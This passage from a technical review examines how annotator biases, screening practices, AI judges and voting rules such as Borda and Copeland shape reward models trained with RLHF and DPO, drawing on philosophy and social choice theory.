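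Simplicity doesn't even distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. For any pair $(p,R)$, the pair $(-p,-R)$ fits equally well, where $-p$ is a planner that does what $p$ would do with all values reversed. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the program's length. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who has a very strong poker hand and stays in against Bob, who has been betting confidently. She may want to win money and think her cards are likely to beat his. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him, and think his confidence means he will probably win. The two goals are exact opposites in that hand, but both lead her to stay in.

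The proof depends on the choice of programming language, since one could devise a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest program. Armstrong and Mindermann exclude this by considering only languages that can express operations like negation briefly. They also argue, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are considerably more complex than absurd ones. They reason that a full account of human irrationality involves a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number influences what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

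BA-DPO avoids most of this ambiguity by assuming that annotators tend to pick the answers they think are better, which excludes Alice's kind of reversal, and that their bias adds a fixed amount for an attribute the developer has named. This leaves one number per attribute undetermined, at least for a connected pool. Choosing the simplest explanation doesn't determine that number either, because there is more than one reasonable way to define simplicity. Ana's and Ben's votes mean that length is worth 1 point if the developer prefers the explanation with the smallest biases, and nothing if the developer prefers the one in which length has no value of its own.

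### What assumptions about known biases can do

People routinely infer each other's wishes from imperfect behaviour. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, built a program that does this by assuming in advance what forms the imperfections take. The agents it models may have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open, and they may give in to temptation. The program represents temptation with hyperbolic discounting, in which a reward at a delay of $d$ is worth $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value. With $k = 1$ and delays in days, \$110 tomorrow is worth \$55 now, so the agent prefers \$100 today. But the same agent prefers \$110 in 31 days to \$100 in 30 days, because their discounted values are \$3.44 and \$3.23. It can therefore plan to wait for the larger reward, then abandon the plan when the smaller one becomes available.

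In the simplest example, an agent taking the shortest path to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop and stops to eat doughnuts. Another branch of the shop was closer to the agent's starting point. Someone who wanted doughnuts from the start would have gone to that branch, and someone immune to temptation would have walked on to the café. The program infers that either the agent's choices are very random or the agent prefers the café but didn't foresee the temptation. In another example, the agent eats doughnuts on two of three outings and goes to the café once. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the agent prefers doughnuts. The program gives a probability of 0.59 that the agent prefers the café, and a higher probability if it assumes from the start that choices are less random.

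So inference is possible, but 0.59 is not much better than even odds, and Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a few actions often fail to identify a single set of preferences. They also showed the agents' routes to 120 people who had already seen evidence that the agent liked the café. In agreement with the program, these people rated temptation, or the effort to avoid it, as the best explanation.

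This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, who list such work among the approaches that deal with specific biases. The program can separate temptation from preference because its designers classified the pull of an immediate reward as a bias. An agent who believes in living for the moment could have taken the same walk without regret. Armstrong and Mindermann call assumptions of this kind normative assumptions, and observation alone cannot supply them. They think people often agree about each other's irrationality because they share such assumptions. On this view, the 120 people and the program agreed because they made the same assumption. That doesn't make the assumption true, but a developer building a system for those people has a decent reason to adopt it.

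Temptation also changes behaviour in a recognisable way that a taste for length may not. It grows as the agent gets closer to the doughnut shop, so the agent's choices change along the way. Ana's preference for length is the same 1.5 points in every pair, and nothing in her choices shows that it is a lapse. A developer could assume that length sways people mainly when they are in a hurry, and compare hurried judgments with careful ones. This would measure the part of the preference that disappears with care, but not a bias that survives reflection. The developer would also have to assume that the careful judgment is the correct one.

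The main point therefore still holds, since something has to come from outside the behaviour, but the reply greatly reduces how much. To correct for one known bias, a developer needs only a defensible view of when that bias operates and what people would choose without it, not a complete theory of human irrationality.

### Which preferences should count

Moral philosophers have argued for decades about whether some preferences should not count. Most of this debate concerns utilitarianism, which judges actions and policies by their total effect on people's welfare. One common version measures welfare by how far people get what they prefer. Bernard Williams imagined a small minority whose mere presence the majority finds very disagreeable. If enough people hold this prejudice strongly enough, removing the minority could increase total welfare by this measure.

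Chang (2000), in *A Liberal Theory of Social Welfare*, reviews this case and the philosopher R. M. Hare's reply that such examples are too fantastic to test a moral theory. According to Hare, real bigots' desires are not intense enough to outweigh their victims' suffering. Chang answers that the desires don't need to be intense, because one can always make the majority larger and the minority smaller.

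An ordinary pool of annotators can illustrate Chang's point. Suppose 100 annotators compare two versions of the same answer, one in the standard language and one in the minority dialect the user wrote in. Ninety-five of them mark the dialect version down by 1 point, so each picks it 27% of the time. The other five speak the dialect and choose that version every time. The pool still picks the dialect version only 31% of the time, and those five could not raise this figure by feeling more strongly, because they already choose it every time. The example is plausible, since Sap and colleagues found that more conservative annotators gave posts in African American English higher toxicity ratings.

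The economist John Harsanyi, who defended utilitarianism, distinguished the preferences people show in their behaviour from their true preferences, which are those they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care, and were in a suitable state of mind. Suppose one of these 95 annotators marks the dialect down because they mistakenly believe it has no consistent grammar, and would stop if they learned otherwise. On Harsanyi's view, their dislike is not a true preference and shouldn't count.

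If the dislike survives, whether Harsanyi would count it depends on its motive. He excluded antisocial preferences, even true ones, and named sadism, envy, resentment and malice as examples. He argued that utilitarian concern for others rests on goodwill, which can't oblige us to help one person hurt another out of ill will. On his view, an annotator who marks down the dialect out of contempt for its speakers loses only that part of their vote, while one who marks it down just because they find it harder to read keeps the whole vote.

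The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin instead distinguished personal preferences, which are about what one gets oneself, from external preferences, which are about what other people get. He argued that a policy that counts external preferences fails to treat everyone as an equal, because it lets a person's share depend on how much others respect or like them. On his view, an annotator's preference for answers in the standard language for their own use should count, but their view that dialect speakers ought to receive answers in the standard language should not, even if it involves no malice.

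Dworkin's test doesn't fit annotation well. Annotators usually judge answers meant for somebody else, so on a literal reading most of their votes express external preferences, even a vote for a clear answer because it will help the user. Such a vote can also be read as an informed guess about what the user wants, rather than a wish about what the user should get, but a developer would have to know which of these the annotator had in mind. Some cases are mixed. An annotator may dislike reading the dialect *because* they look down on the people who speak it, in which case a personal preference has an external origin. Chang treats preferences of this type as a separate problem.

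Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, first published in 1986, starts from preferences so perverse that they forfeit any claim to respect. He points out that a theory based only on satisfaction can't distinguish between what a starving person gains from better food and what the same person gains from sadism. His remedy, as the title suggests, is to clean up preferences before counting them. Whether to remove an annotator's preference then depends on how bad it must be to forfeit respect. Open contempt for dialect speakers is probably bad enough, while a mild sense that the dialect is out of place in a serious answer probably isn't. But 95 people with that mild sense affect the reward model as much as 95 people with contempt if they mark answers down by the same amount.

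All three criteria depend on the reasons for a preference, which preference data leave out. The economist Amartya Sen concluded from similar cases that judgments of welfare need information other than how satisfied people are. Chang reports Goodin's objection that people's reasons for wanting something are still information about their preferences. Either way, someone has to ask annotators why they chose as they did, and annotators who know that contempt will disqualify their vote have a motive to say that the dialect is hard to read.

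Even if the developer decides that the full point that annotators deduct for the dialect is prejudice, the developer still has to choose how often the corrected model should use the dialect. The reference model may hardly ever use it, and a target of one half makes little sense, since most users don't write in it. The developer might decide that the model should answer in the dialect when the user does, but some speakers might find that patronising.

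### The designer's values

The obvious objection to all such filters is that they replace the annotators' values with the designer's. Harsanyi held that a person's own wants must be the final criterion of what is good for that person, but excluded some of those wants on grounds the person might reject. He also admitted that he knew of no clear formal criterion for separating legitimate from illegitimate interests. Chang openly describes the exclusion of racist and malicious preferences as part of a *liberal* theory, which an annotator who isn't a liberal need not accept. Designers are also likely to overlook prejudices they share. Designers who speak the standard language may see the annotator's dislike of the dialect as a concern for clarity, and the five annotators who always choose the dialect as the biased ones.

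There is evidence that such classifications vary between observers. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. They also cite work on a well-known puzzle about gambles, in which people disagreed about which choice was rational and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. They conclude that an observer who divides someone's behaviour into preferences and irrationality also reveals something about the observer's own culture and history. Asking annotators to assess themselves doesn't avoid this, because people's accounts of their own values change with details as trivial as the order of the questions.

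The objection is strongest against a designer who applies a filter without saying so. It is weaker as an argument for having no filter, because a designer who leaves the votes alone is also making a choice, which is to treat all of the shared dislike of the dialect as a judgment of quality, whoever happened to be in the pool. Ferrara and colleagues accept that the choice is normative and recommend involving the people it affects. Here they include dialect speakers and other users, who may well disagree.

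## Choosing, instructing and screening annotators, or replacing them with AI judges

Developers affect bias before they fit any model, when they decide which annotators to hire, how to phrase the question and whose answers to keep. They can also replace the annotators with an AI model. Any of these decisions can reduce a bias without a statistical correction, but each also gives more weight to someone's judgment.

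### Who judges

Recruitment changes the shared bias because that bias is an average over the pool of annotators. Suppose people in one group have a bias of 1.5 towards long answers and people in another have a bias of −0.5. If three quarters of the annotators come from the first group, the shared bias is 1.0. Hiring equal numbers from both lowers it to 0.5, although no individual has become less biased. Someone still has to decide which characteristics to balance and whether equal numbers are right.

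In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied how much the make-up of an annotator pool matters. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany, and each person rated five answers that a model without safety filters had written in response to prompts about gender. Participants used five-point scales for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings. Men rated the answers 18% less toxic than women did. Black participants rated them 44% more emotionally aware than white participants did, and conservatives rated them about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did. The percentages come from a regression for ordered categories, so they probably describe the odds of a higher rating, not the average score.

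The researchers then used DPO to train separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and repeated this with seven base models. In further experiments, they kept the raters the same and changed the rating scale or how they handled disagreement. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, scored the trained models' answers.

| Change in the training data | Quality scored | Effect on the score |
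|---|---|---|
| Women's ratings instead of men's | Toxicity | −0.035 |
| Liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' | Emotional awareness | +0.049 |
| White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' | Emotional awareness | +0.046 |
| Five-point scale instead of a binary one | Toxicity | −0.044 |
| All ratings instead of the majority's | Toxicity | −0.084 |

For toxicity, how disagreements were handled mattered more than the raters' gender. But the experiments changed one factor at a time, so they don't show whether, for example, majority voting widens the gap between models trained on men's ratings and models trained on women's.

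Black and conservative participants found the original answers more emotionally aware, yet the models trained on their ratings scored lower on emotional awareness. This may be because people who are already satisfied give a model less to improve. GPT-4o-mini's scoring may also be closer to how white and liberal participants judge emotional awareness. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but the experts may have leaned the same way. The experiment is good evidence that the annotator pool affects the model, but weaker evidence about which pool produces a better one.

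Ali and colleagues interpret the last row of the table as a sign that disagreement carries useful information. Compared with an untrained model, training on all ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, and majority voting lowered it by 0.158. Training only on answers whose raters all agreed lowered it by just 0.039, but raters disagreed on 85% of the answers, which left little training data. Averaging the ratings lowered the score by 0.229, nearly as much as keeping them all. An average leaves one label per answer, just as a majority vote does, so the advantage seems to come more from preserving intermediate ratings than from preserving each dissenter's opinion. A majority vote is also a poor summary here, because about three people rated each answer on a five-point scale, and often no two of them will have agreed.

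Balancing an annotator pool by demographics only roughly balances its biases. Within each of the gender, political and ethnic groups that Ali and colleagues compared, Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was only 0.33 to 0.44, so members of the same group still often disagreed. Annotation tools also limit who can take part. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data annotation, cites an estimate that about 60% of potential contributors in emerging economies have only a smartphone, while most annotation software needs a desktop computer.

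### How to put the question

Developers generally ask for comparisons because they expect people to find them easier than scoring answers one at a time. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this with 33 computer science students, who judged 720 pairs of answers from a public Anthropic dataset both ways. The students rated single answers from 1 to 5, and they compared paired answers by choosing one or neither and saying how large the difference was. Two students judged each pair.

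Agreement between students was about the same in both formats, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for ratings and 0.43 for comparisons. But the same student's ratings and comparisons gave the same result, either the same winner or a tie, only 60% of the time, about as often as two different students agreed when comparing (59%). In 28% of cases the student saw a tie in one format and a winner in the other, and in 12% the winner changed. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency. No student repeated the same format, but people who did so in the small retest described earlier agreed with themselves only 68% of the time.

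The format also affected which answers divided the students most, with only about 25% overlap between the sets of most divisive answers in each format. A developer who sets aside "ambiguous" examples is therefore selecting them partly by how the question was asked.

Asking annotators both to compare answers and to rate them individually can help identify a bias. When comparing, the students chose the first answer 43% of the time and the second 37%, which could reflect a habit of picking whichever came first. But the first answers also received higher ratings when students saw them alone, so Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that these answers were simply better.

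Comparisons may encourage people to rely on length, but they can distinguish levels of quality better than rubric scoring. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 legal tasks, telling it to make each one excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and nuance. Fifty-one practising lawyers then either compared two responses or scored them against a rubric, a list of criteria written by legal experts for the task. The lawyers favoured the response written to the higher level 66.9% of the time when comparing, against 54.2% when using the rubric. Comparisons took a median of 1.9 minutes, against 4.7 for rubric scoring.

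The higher-level responses were usually longer, however. To separate the two, the researchers regenerated the lower-level responses so that these became the longer ones, and had returning lawyers judge 300 matched comparisons. Let $q$ be the advantage that the higher-level response gets from everything except length, and $\ell$ the advantage it gets from being longer, both in percentage points above an even chance. In simplified form, the calculation is

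$$\text{original advantage} = q + \ell, \qquad \text{advantage after the reversal} = q - \ell$$

$\ell$ is half the difference between the two. On these assumptions, about 66% of the original advantage was associated with length. If the same share holds for the whole dataset, length accounts for 11 of the 17 points by which 66.9% exceeds 50%. After the reversal, the higher-level response would win about 45% of the time.

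Yang and colleagues warn against calling all of this bias. Good legal work often covers unusual cases and competing interpretations, which makes it longer. The calculation also assumes that regenerating a response changes nothing else that matters to the lawyers. Still, the lawyers had a median of ten years in practice, so the question remains even when annotators are experts. The result also weakens the case for comparisons, since a lawyer who always picked the longer response would have looked accurate by the study's standard.

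A rubric could in principle stop annotators from rewarding length by telling them what to look for instead. The rubrics in this study barely distinguished the levels, and about three quarters of the comparisons on individual criteria were ties. Rubrics also replace part of the annotators' idea of quality with the rubric writers' own. Instructions are meant to do this, but a bias the writers share enters the rubric and affects everyone who follows it.

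### Screening out annotators

Developers need to detect annotators who click at random. They can compare each person's answers with those of other annotators, or with "gold" answers that the designers have fixed in advance. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists both options among the decisions behind RLHF. But *The Consensus Trap* argues that common measures of agreement reward developers for removing people or labels that differ from the rest, whatever the reason.

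This happens in the earlier example, in which 95 annotators chose a dialect version 27% of the time and five dialect speakers always chose it. The majority almost always favours the standard language, so each of the 95 agrees with the majority about 73% of the time and the five dialect speakers almost never do. Someone who clicks at random agrees half the time. If the developer drops everyone who agrees less than 40% of the time, the random clicker stays and all five dialect speakers are removed. The share of choices for the dialect version then falls from 31% to 27%, and the average agreement between two annotators rises from 58% to 61%, which makes the data look slightly more reliable.

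Dropping contested examples has a similar effect. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the 13% of comparisons on which their students disagreed most, kappa rose from 0.43 to 0.72. They interpret this as a sign that the remaining data are high quality, but removing the largest disagreements would raise agreement even if every one of them were sincere. Filtering out inconsistent annotators can also change the labels. When Ghafouri and colleagues did this, the majority harm label flipped for 18.6% of prompts.

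Gold answers don't depend on what the majority prefers. They work well on factual questions, since an annotator who repeatedly prefers wrong arithmetic is careless or unqualified. On questions of taste or values, they test whether the annotator agrees with the designers. If the designers think standard language is always better, the five dialect speakers fail again. If they think a user who writes in dialect should get an answer in dialect, most of the 95 fail. Gold answers can therefore remove a bias that nearly all annotators share, which screening for agreement with the majority can't do, but only by judging annotators against the designers' opinion.

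Annotators may also adapt to the test. According to *The Consensus Trap*, some workers, especially in poorer countries, guess what the client wants instead of saying what they think because they fear not being paid. If the five dialect speakers start choosing the standard version to keep their jobs, the developer gets more uniform data without dismissing anyone. No correction can recover their preference, because the data no longer contain it.

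The review does not measure how often any of this happens in preference data. It draws on studies of many annotation tasks, and 256 of its 346 papers come from three conferences on human-computer interaction, collaborative work, and fairness. Only 18 come from NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, for which the reviewers used a stricter filter. So its sources probably include more critics of screening than developers who depend on it. Developers can't simply abandon screening, but they can ask annotators the same question twice and treat random disagreement differently from consistent disagreement. The random clicker gives conflicting answers to the repeated question, while the dialect speakers answer consistently.

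### AI judges

Developers increasingly have a language model compare the answers instead of human annotators, because it is cheap and fast. One approach is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. The developer writes principles, and a model uses them to judge answers. Ali and colleagues point out that this bypasses disagreement among annotators by fixing the principles in advance. The outcome depends on who wrote the principles and how the model interprets them.

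AI judges are also biased. Zheng and colleagues found in 2023 that they tended to favour longer answers, answers in the first position, and answers from models similar to themselves. Developers can reduce the preference for the first position by asking the judge twice, with the order reversed the second time, but this doesn't reduce the preference for longer answers. Collecting more labels from the same model doesn't either, because they all come from one annotator with the same biases.

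Using several different models as judges doesn't necessarily add much variety. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with one another more than people did, which they take as a possible sign of bias and a lack of diversity. Models also differ in how closely they agree with people. In *JudgmentBench*, comparisons by GPT-5.4 and by lawyers each produced a ranking of the three quality levels for every task, and the two sets of rankings had an average correlation of only 0.38. For the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, the average correlation with the lawyers' rankings was 0.61.

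Having people check the AI's labels is only a partial remedy. *The Consensus Trap* reports that workers are much more likely to confirm a machine's plausible suggestion than to make the effort to disagree. A person who would have chosen the short answer may approve the long one because the model has already recommended it.

### Correcting the AI with human labels

Instead of asking people to check everything, a developer can collect independent human judgments on a small sample and use them to correct the rest. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, build this into DPO. Suppose an AI model has labelled $N$ comparisons, and both people and the AI have labelled another $n$. Let $\hat z$ be the AI's choice, $z$ the human choice, and $L(z)$ the DPO loss for a comparison with that label. The corrected loss is

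$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\big[L(\hat z_j) - L(z_j)\big]$$

The first term is the ordinary training loss on AI labels. The second subtracts an estimate of how much the loss changes when AI labels replace human ones. The weights $w_j$ adjust for differences between the answers in the two sets.

If the AI picks the longer answer in 80% of comparisons while people pick it in 73%, the method estimates a bias of 7 points and removes it. With enough data, training proceeds as if people had labelled everything. The method needs fewer human labels when the AI usually agrees with people. In the researchers' error bound, a disagreement rate of 10% cuts the part of the error that comes from the human sample to about a third.

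But the human labels are the standard here. Xia and colleagues define bias as any difference between the AI's preferences and those of people. If people pick the longer of two equally good answers 73% of the time because of a shared bias of 1, the corrected labels contain that whole bias. This follows from the formula, since on average the two terms with AI labels cancel:

$$\mathbb{E}[L(\hat z)] - \mathbb{E}[L(\hat z) - L(z)] = \mathbb{E}[L(z)]$$

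This leaves the loss on human labels, which includes $\bar\theta$. If the AI favours longer answers exactly as much as people do, the estimated bias is zero and the method changes nothing. The method would make an AI judge worse if it picked the longer of these answers only half the time, because the correction would add 23 points to its unbiased 50%.

The experiments mostly test recovery from random errors. In a summarisation task, the researchers flipped 40% of human choices at random to imitate a poor AI judge, then restored the original choice for a fifth of the comparisons. Ordinary DPO on this mixture beat reference summaries 65% of the time, compared with 79% for the corrected method and 80% for DPO on all the original human choices. But random flips don't favour long answers or any other attribute. In a more realistic test on dialogue, a small model supplied the labels and a larger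 one stood in for the human annotators. The correction raised the win rate from 72% to 79%, compared with 84% when the larger model labelled everything. This suggests the method can also handle systematic errors, although the test measured them against another AI's choices rather than people's.

### Correcting people with an AI judge

Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, do the reverse. They start with human comparisons and have a language model estimate the probability $D$ that a person's choice reflects a cognitive bias. A typical case is judging it more probable that a woman is a bank teller and a feminist than that she is a bank teller. The training then gives each comparison its own factor $w$:

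$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(w\,[r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)]\big), \qquad w = \sigma\big(k(d_0 - D)\big)$$

The threshold $d_0$ sets where the discount begins, and $k$ sets how abruptly. With $d_0 = 0.5$ and $k = 10$, a choice that the judge rates 10% likely to be biased has a factor of 0.98, and one rated 90% likely has a factor of 0.02. At the start of training, a trusted vote therefore affects the scores about 55 times as strongly as a suspect one. Even if three people in four choose the biased answer, the reward model eventually scores the other answer about 3.6 points higher.

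The researchers tested this on questions covering 29 cognitive biases, with simulated annotators who chose the biased answer three times out of four. A model trained this way gave the right answer 67.6% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training and about 1.8% for models trained with a fixed factor.

These gains depend on how well the judge recognises each bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points for the 21 kinds of bias that the judge identified more than 85% of the time, but by at most 1 point for the four it identified less than 55% of the time. The researchers used 20 labelled examples of each bias to reverse the judge's verdicts where these were systematically wrong, and chose $k$ and $d_0$ by checking against known correct answers.

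Questions about what a user prefers have no such answers. Horter and colleagues acknowledge that overruling what people say they want risks paternalism, but reply that their model does so only where long-running psychological experiments have shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for correcting errors of probability, but it doesn't cover a taste for long answers or a dislike of a dialect. They also left out examples of stereotyping because they regard it as a social rather than a cognitive bias. If a developer used the method on social biases anyway, the judge's opinions, which come partly from human feedback, would decide whose votes count.

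### What developers disclose

Outsiders can rarely tell which of these practices shaped a particular model. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* finds that developers select, instruct and check annotators in very different ways. Developers' technical reports often explain these choices only partly or not at all.

These gaps make it hard to interpret the figures that developers do publish. High agreement between annotators could mean that the instructions were clear, that the pool was uniform, or that the developer had removed the people who disagreed. To tell these apart, a reader would need to know how many annotators the developer dropped, what test it used to drop them, and who wrote the gold answers.

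## How the rule for combining judgments decides who prevails

Even if a developer could remove every error and bias from the annotators' judgments, people with different tastes and values would still disagree. A single model can't give each of them their favourite answer, so the developer would need a rule for settling conflicts. Social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups turn individual preferences into collective decisions, compares such rules. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that preference training applies a voting rule even when its designers intend to take no position on how to combine preferences.

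Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, give an example with five people and three colours. Two people rank the colours red, green, blue, and three rank them blue, red, green. One way to choose a winner is the Borda count, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. A colour gets one point each time a person prefers it to another colour:

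| Colour | Points against red | Points against green | Points against blue | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | – | 5 | 2 | 7 |
| Blue | 3 | 3 | – | 6 |
| Green | 0 | – | 2 | 2 |

Red wins, although three of the five people put blue first. A reward model trained on all these people's comparisons would also put red first, because the Bradley-Terry model ranks answers by Borda count.

### The voting rule inside the reward model

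To see why, write the Borda score of an answer $y$ as the probability that a random annotator prefers it to a random alternative:

$$B(y) = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big]$$

Here $z$ comes from the answers that the developer samples for comparison, and an answer drawn against itself counts as a tie. Assume that the developer has unlimited judgments and that the reward model can give every answer any score. At the minimum of the Bradley-Terry loss, a small change to any one score makes no difference, so the derivative with respect to each $r(y)$ is zero. This gives

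$$\mathbb{E}_z\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(z))\big] = \mathbb{E}_z\big[P(y \succ z)\big] = B(y)$$

In words, the model's predicted average win rate for each answer equals the real one. Let $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_z[\sigma(t - r(z))]$, so that $B(y) = f(r(y))$. Because $f$ is strictly increasing and the same for every answer, ranking answers by Borda score gives the same order as ranking them by reward.

For the three colours, the best-fitting scores put red 0.31 above blue and blue 1.24 above green. The reward model predicts that people choose red over blue 58% of the time, but they do so only 40% of the time. If the reference model gives red and blue equally often and $\beta$ is 0.1, the ideal policy gives red in about 95% of the cases where it gives red or blue.

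Halpern and colleagues trace the equation above to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 paper on tournament results. Bradley and Terry rediscovered it in 1952, and Lester Ford in 1957, though all of them assumed that the Bradley-Terry model had produced the results. Anderson and colleagues stated the link with Borda in nearly its present form in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, restated it for RLHF, where the annotator's identity affects the judgment but is never given to the reward model.

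Borda favours options that are broadly acceptable. Everybody in the example ranks red first or second, while two people rank blue last. Halpern and colleagues describe the typical winner as a compromise that no group strongly objects to, and mention the classic criticism that the rule favours bland answers over distinctive ones.

Real reward models can't set each answer's score independently, because they calculate all scores from the same parameters. They can therefore violate even the modest requirement of unanimity, that an answer should score higher than another if every annotator prefers it. Borda satisfies this requirement, but *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024) proves that a reward model which only adds up weighted features of the answers can rank such a pair the wrong way round. The model has to fit all comparisons at once, and may get a unanimous one wrong if the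 features that distinguish those two answers matter more in other comparisons. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that reweighting the loss can restore unanimity.

### Taking majority votes first

Many developers keep only the majority's choice for each comparison. This affects the number of errors, as the jury theorem describes, but it also changes the voting rule from Borda's to Copeland's, which ranks answers by how many others they defeat in a majority vote. The rule changes even if nobody makes an error. Every $P(y \succ z)$ in the proof above becomes 0 or 1, so an answer's Borda score becomes the share of alternatives it defeats.

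Blue beats both other colours, red beats only green, and green beats neither, so blue wins. The two people who put red first don't affect the label for red versus blue, which would be the same if all five preferred blue.

Collecting a single judgment per pair has a similar effect. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a result by Xiao and colleagues (2025) that RLHF then follows the majority on each pair and ranks a Condorcet winner first. A Condorcet winner is an answer that defeats every other in a majority vote, as blue does. This is unsurprising for the recorded judgments, because the only judgment on a pair is automatically the majority. But that judgment may not match the majority of the wider group. If one of the five people is chosen at random to compare blue with red, that person picks red 40% of the time.

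### Who wins depends on which answers are in the sample

Red wins under Borda only because of green, which nobody puts first. In a straight contest, blue beats red by three votes to two. Suppose green makes up a share $g$ of the sampled answers. Against green, red wins 40 percentage points more often than blue does (100% compared with 60%). Against red or blue, blue does 10 points better than red. The difference between their Borda scores is therefore

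$$B(\text{red}) - B(\text{blue}) = 0.4\,g - 0.1\,(1-g) = 0.5\,g - 0.1$$

Red wins if green makes up more than a fifth of the sample, and blue wins if it makes up less. With four red answers, four blue and one green, blue wins. If the developer then adds two paraphrases of the green answer, green's share rises to three in eleven and red wins, even though no one's preferences have changed.

Such paraphrases are common in preference data, because language models tend to produce a few answers in many wordings. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, call them approximate clones. They define a method as robust if adding a sufficiently close copy of an answer changes the learned scores as little as one likes, and prove that standard reward fitting is not robust. Their remedy gives each answer $y$ a weight $w(y)$, the share of all possible answers that are closer to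 it than to any other answer in the sample. Each comparison then counts in proportion to the product of two weights:

$$-\sum_{y,z} w(y)\,w(z)\,P(y \succ z)\,\log \sigma\big(r(y) - r(z)\big)$$

They add a small penalty on large scores. Suppose three answers sit at three corners of a square, with weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. If a fourth answer is added very close to the third, the two mostly share the third's original weight. Their combined weight is 0.42, and the weights of the first two answers fall to 0.34 and 0.24.

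Procaccia and colleagues tested this on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and also played three types of annotator, who valued food, art and romance differently. The standard method gave romance the highest average reward at first, but gave art the highest after the researchers added near-copies. The weighted method's rewards barely changed. The researchers built this case to show the problem, and they say it isn't evidence of how often clones distort real training. Ordinary answers about Paris may not fall into such distinct categories.

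The weights also depend on how the developer measures distance between answers, and the guarantee assumes that annotators barely distinguish between close answers. The five dialect speakers in the earlier example violate this assumption if the measure counts an answer in dialect as close to its standard translation. The method stops the share of green from depending on the number of paraphrases, but it doesn't determine what that share should be.

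### Strength of preference

Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Suppose 80% of users lose 1 unit of value from seeing this information, while 20% gain 20 units because they could not otherwise afford college. The average gain is 3.2 units, but responses without the information win 80% of the comparisons, so training makes the chatbot mention it less.

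If people choose without random error, an answer's Borda score is the average of its percentile in each person's own ranking of the answers. Moving from the 90th percentile to the top adds at most ten points to a person's contribution, however much they gain from the improvement. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that, under mild conditions, Borda gives the same ranking as average utility if the differences between people amount to the same kind of random noise for every answer. The two rankings can differ when particular answers matter far more to some people than to others.

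No other method can reliably recover average utility from anonymous comparisons. Procaccia and colleagues prove that the error can be arbitrarily large even with two annotators and two answers. Someone who almost always picks the same answer may prefer it by 10 points or by 100, and their choices look the same in both cases.

How much can this cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the loss by what social choice theorists call distortion. They give each person a utility between 0 and 1 for every answer, and assume that each person follows their own Bradley-Terry model:

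$$P_i(y \succ z) = \sigma\big(\gamma\,[u_i(y) - u_i(z)]\big)$$

$\gamma$ measures how strongly utilities affect choices. With $\gamma = 5$, someone picks the better answer 73% of the time when the utility gap is 0.2, and 99% of the time when it is 1. Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst case over all populations, so a perfect method has a distortion of 1.

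To put numbers on their central example, suppose $\gamma = 5$ and 20 of 100 people have a utility of 1 for answer A and 0 for all the others. The other 80 have a utility of 0 for A and 0.1 for all the others. The first group nearly always picks A and the second picks it 38% of the time, so A wins half of its comparisons. Comparisons between the other answers are also even. The data look the same as if everyone were indifferent, yet A has an average utility of 0.20 and each other answer only 0.08. If there are many answers and each person judges only one pair, no rule can identify A except by luck. The minority's preference is ten times as strong as the majority's, but it moves the probability of each vote only about four times as far from 50%, because the logistic curve flattens.

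The general lower bound for one comparison per person, when there are many answers, is

$$\text{distortion} \;\ge\; \frac{\gamma}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\gamma}}{1-e^{-\gamma}}$$

This lower bound is about 2.5 for $\gamma = 5$ and 5 for $\gamma = 10$. With several comparisons from each person, a rule could use correlations between them, but the bound still holds for any rule that, when one answer loses to every other, gives that answer at most an equal share of probability. Borda is such a rule, and its worst-case distortion is higher than the bound. For large $\gamma$ it is at least about $\gamma$, and it never exceeds the square of the lower bound, which is 6.4 for $\gamma = 5$. RLHF without a drift penalty has the same distortion as Borda, and Gölz and colleagues show that DPO is equivalent to RLHF in this analysis.

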